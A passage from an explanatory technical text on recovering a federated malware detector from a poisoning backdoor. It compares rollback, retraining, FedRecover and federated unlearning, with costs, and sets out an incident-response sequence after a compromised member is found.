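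Secure aggregation can make this kind of tracing impossible, since the coordinator learns only the sum of the updates. In the example, it would see that the parameter had received a total push of about 1.0. Any of the ten sites could have been the attacker and produced the same recorded sums, so no later analysis of the sums can identify which one it was. To trace the attacker, the coordinator needs to have collected commitments to the updates during training, or processed the updates in protected hardware that kept an encrypted log.

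Without either, the federation could retrain with different subsets of members and see which subsets produce the backdoor. In principle, four well-chosen divisions would identify one culprit among ten. But a culprit who knows about the investigation can behave honestly, and a model trained by members who have no samples of the family would miss it even without poisoning.

### What each repair costs

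The quickest repair is to roll back to an older detector, though the federation loses whatever it has learned since. Rollback requires dated copies of the global model and some idea of when the attack began, which Cao and colleagues note the server often doesn't know. Family tests can help estimate this, since running 20 samples through each of 200 saved models takes only 4,000 predictions and shows when recall fell. If the attacker was active from the start, or the family appeared only recently, there may be no good model to return to.

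Retraining from scratch without the culprit removes its influence completely, but every remaining member has to repeat the whole training. The new model also lacks anything useful that only the culprit's data contained. If there was a second attacker, the backdoor may come back.

FedRecover reduces the work of retraining by estimating most of the honest members' updates. It starts a new model and, in each round, corrects the members' stored updates from the original training for the difference between the new model and the old one, using the same kind of formula as FLDetector. Members compute real updates in the first and last few rounds, at regular intervals in between, and whenever an estimate looks too large. In a test on handwritten digits with a trimmed mean and 40 malicious members, a backdoor had a 100% success rate. Both FedRecover and full retraining lowered it to 1%, with the same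 7% error rate on ordinary inputs, but with FedRecover members computed updates in 88% fewer rounds on average. Cao and colleagues' proof that the result stays close to full retraining assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have.

Federated unlearning tries to remove one member's influence from a trained model. The simplest version subtracts the member's stored updates, weighted as they were in the average, and then lets the others train for a few more rounds. The subtraction is inexact because, after the first poisoned round, the honest members were computing their updates from a poisoned model. Another version trains several separate models and retrains only those the culprit helped train. The voting design with five groups of two would allow this, since one culprit affects only one of the five models. Cao and colleagues object that such methods require training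 differently from the start and save little retraining if there are culprits in several groups.

| Repair | Work for the remaining members | What the coordinator must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | None | Dated copies of the global model |
| Retraining without the culprit | All of the training again | The training settings; members need their old data |
| FedRecover | 12% of the training in one test | Every global model and every member's updates |
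| Subtracting the culprit's updates | A few rounds | The culprit's updates and their weights |
| Retraining one group's model | That group's training only | Separate models from the beginning |

Storage is not a serious obstacle for a small federation. For ten members and 200 rounds, the updates take up about 18 MB for a detector with 2,300 parameters and about 80 GB for a model with ten million. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the archive contains the individual updates that secure aggregation is supposed to hide. For ten companies with a small detector, full retraining is probably practical and is the easiest repair to trust. The work FedRecover saves matters more for phones and household devices.

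### After a member is found compromised

Some steps can't wait for the investigation, and others depend on its results. A reasonable order would be:

1. The coordinator stops training and suspends the member's updates, votes and access to new models, since each new model would show the attacker what got through.
2. It preserves all stored models, updates and votes before any routine deletion.
3. The other members return to an older release that passes the family tests, or run their local detectors and signatures alongside the shared one.
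4. The member establishes when the intruder arrived and which data and systems the intruder could reach. The coordinator compares this with the dates on which recall fell.
5. The coordinator traces the poisoned updates and checks whether any other member's updates had the same effect, particularly if members share a supplier.
6. The federation retrains or recovers the detector without the culprit, and every member tests the result on its private samples before release.
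7. Members use the repaired detector to rescan the files and traffic that the poisoned one let through. The attacker presumably planted the backdoor in order to use it, so the malware may already be on their machines.
8. The compromised member rejoins once it has rebuilt its systems and checked its training data. Even a site that follows the protocol perfectly would plant the backdoor again if its old recordings still contained the attacker's traffic.
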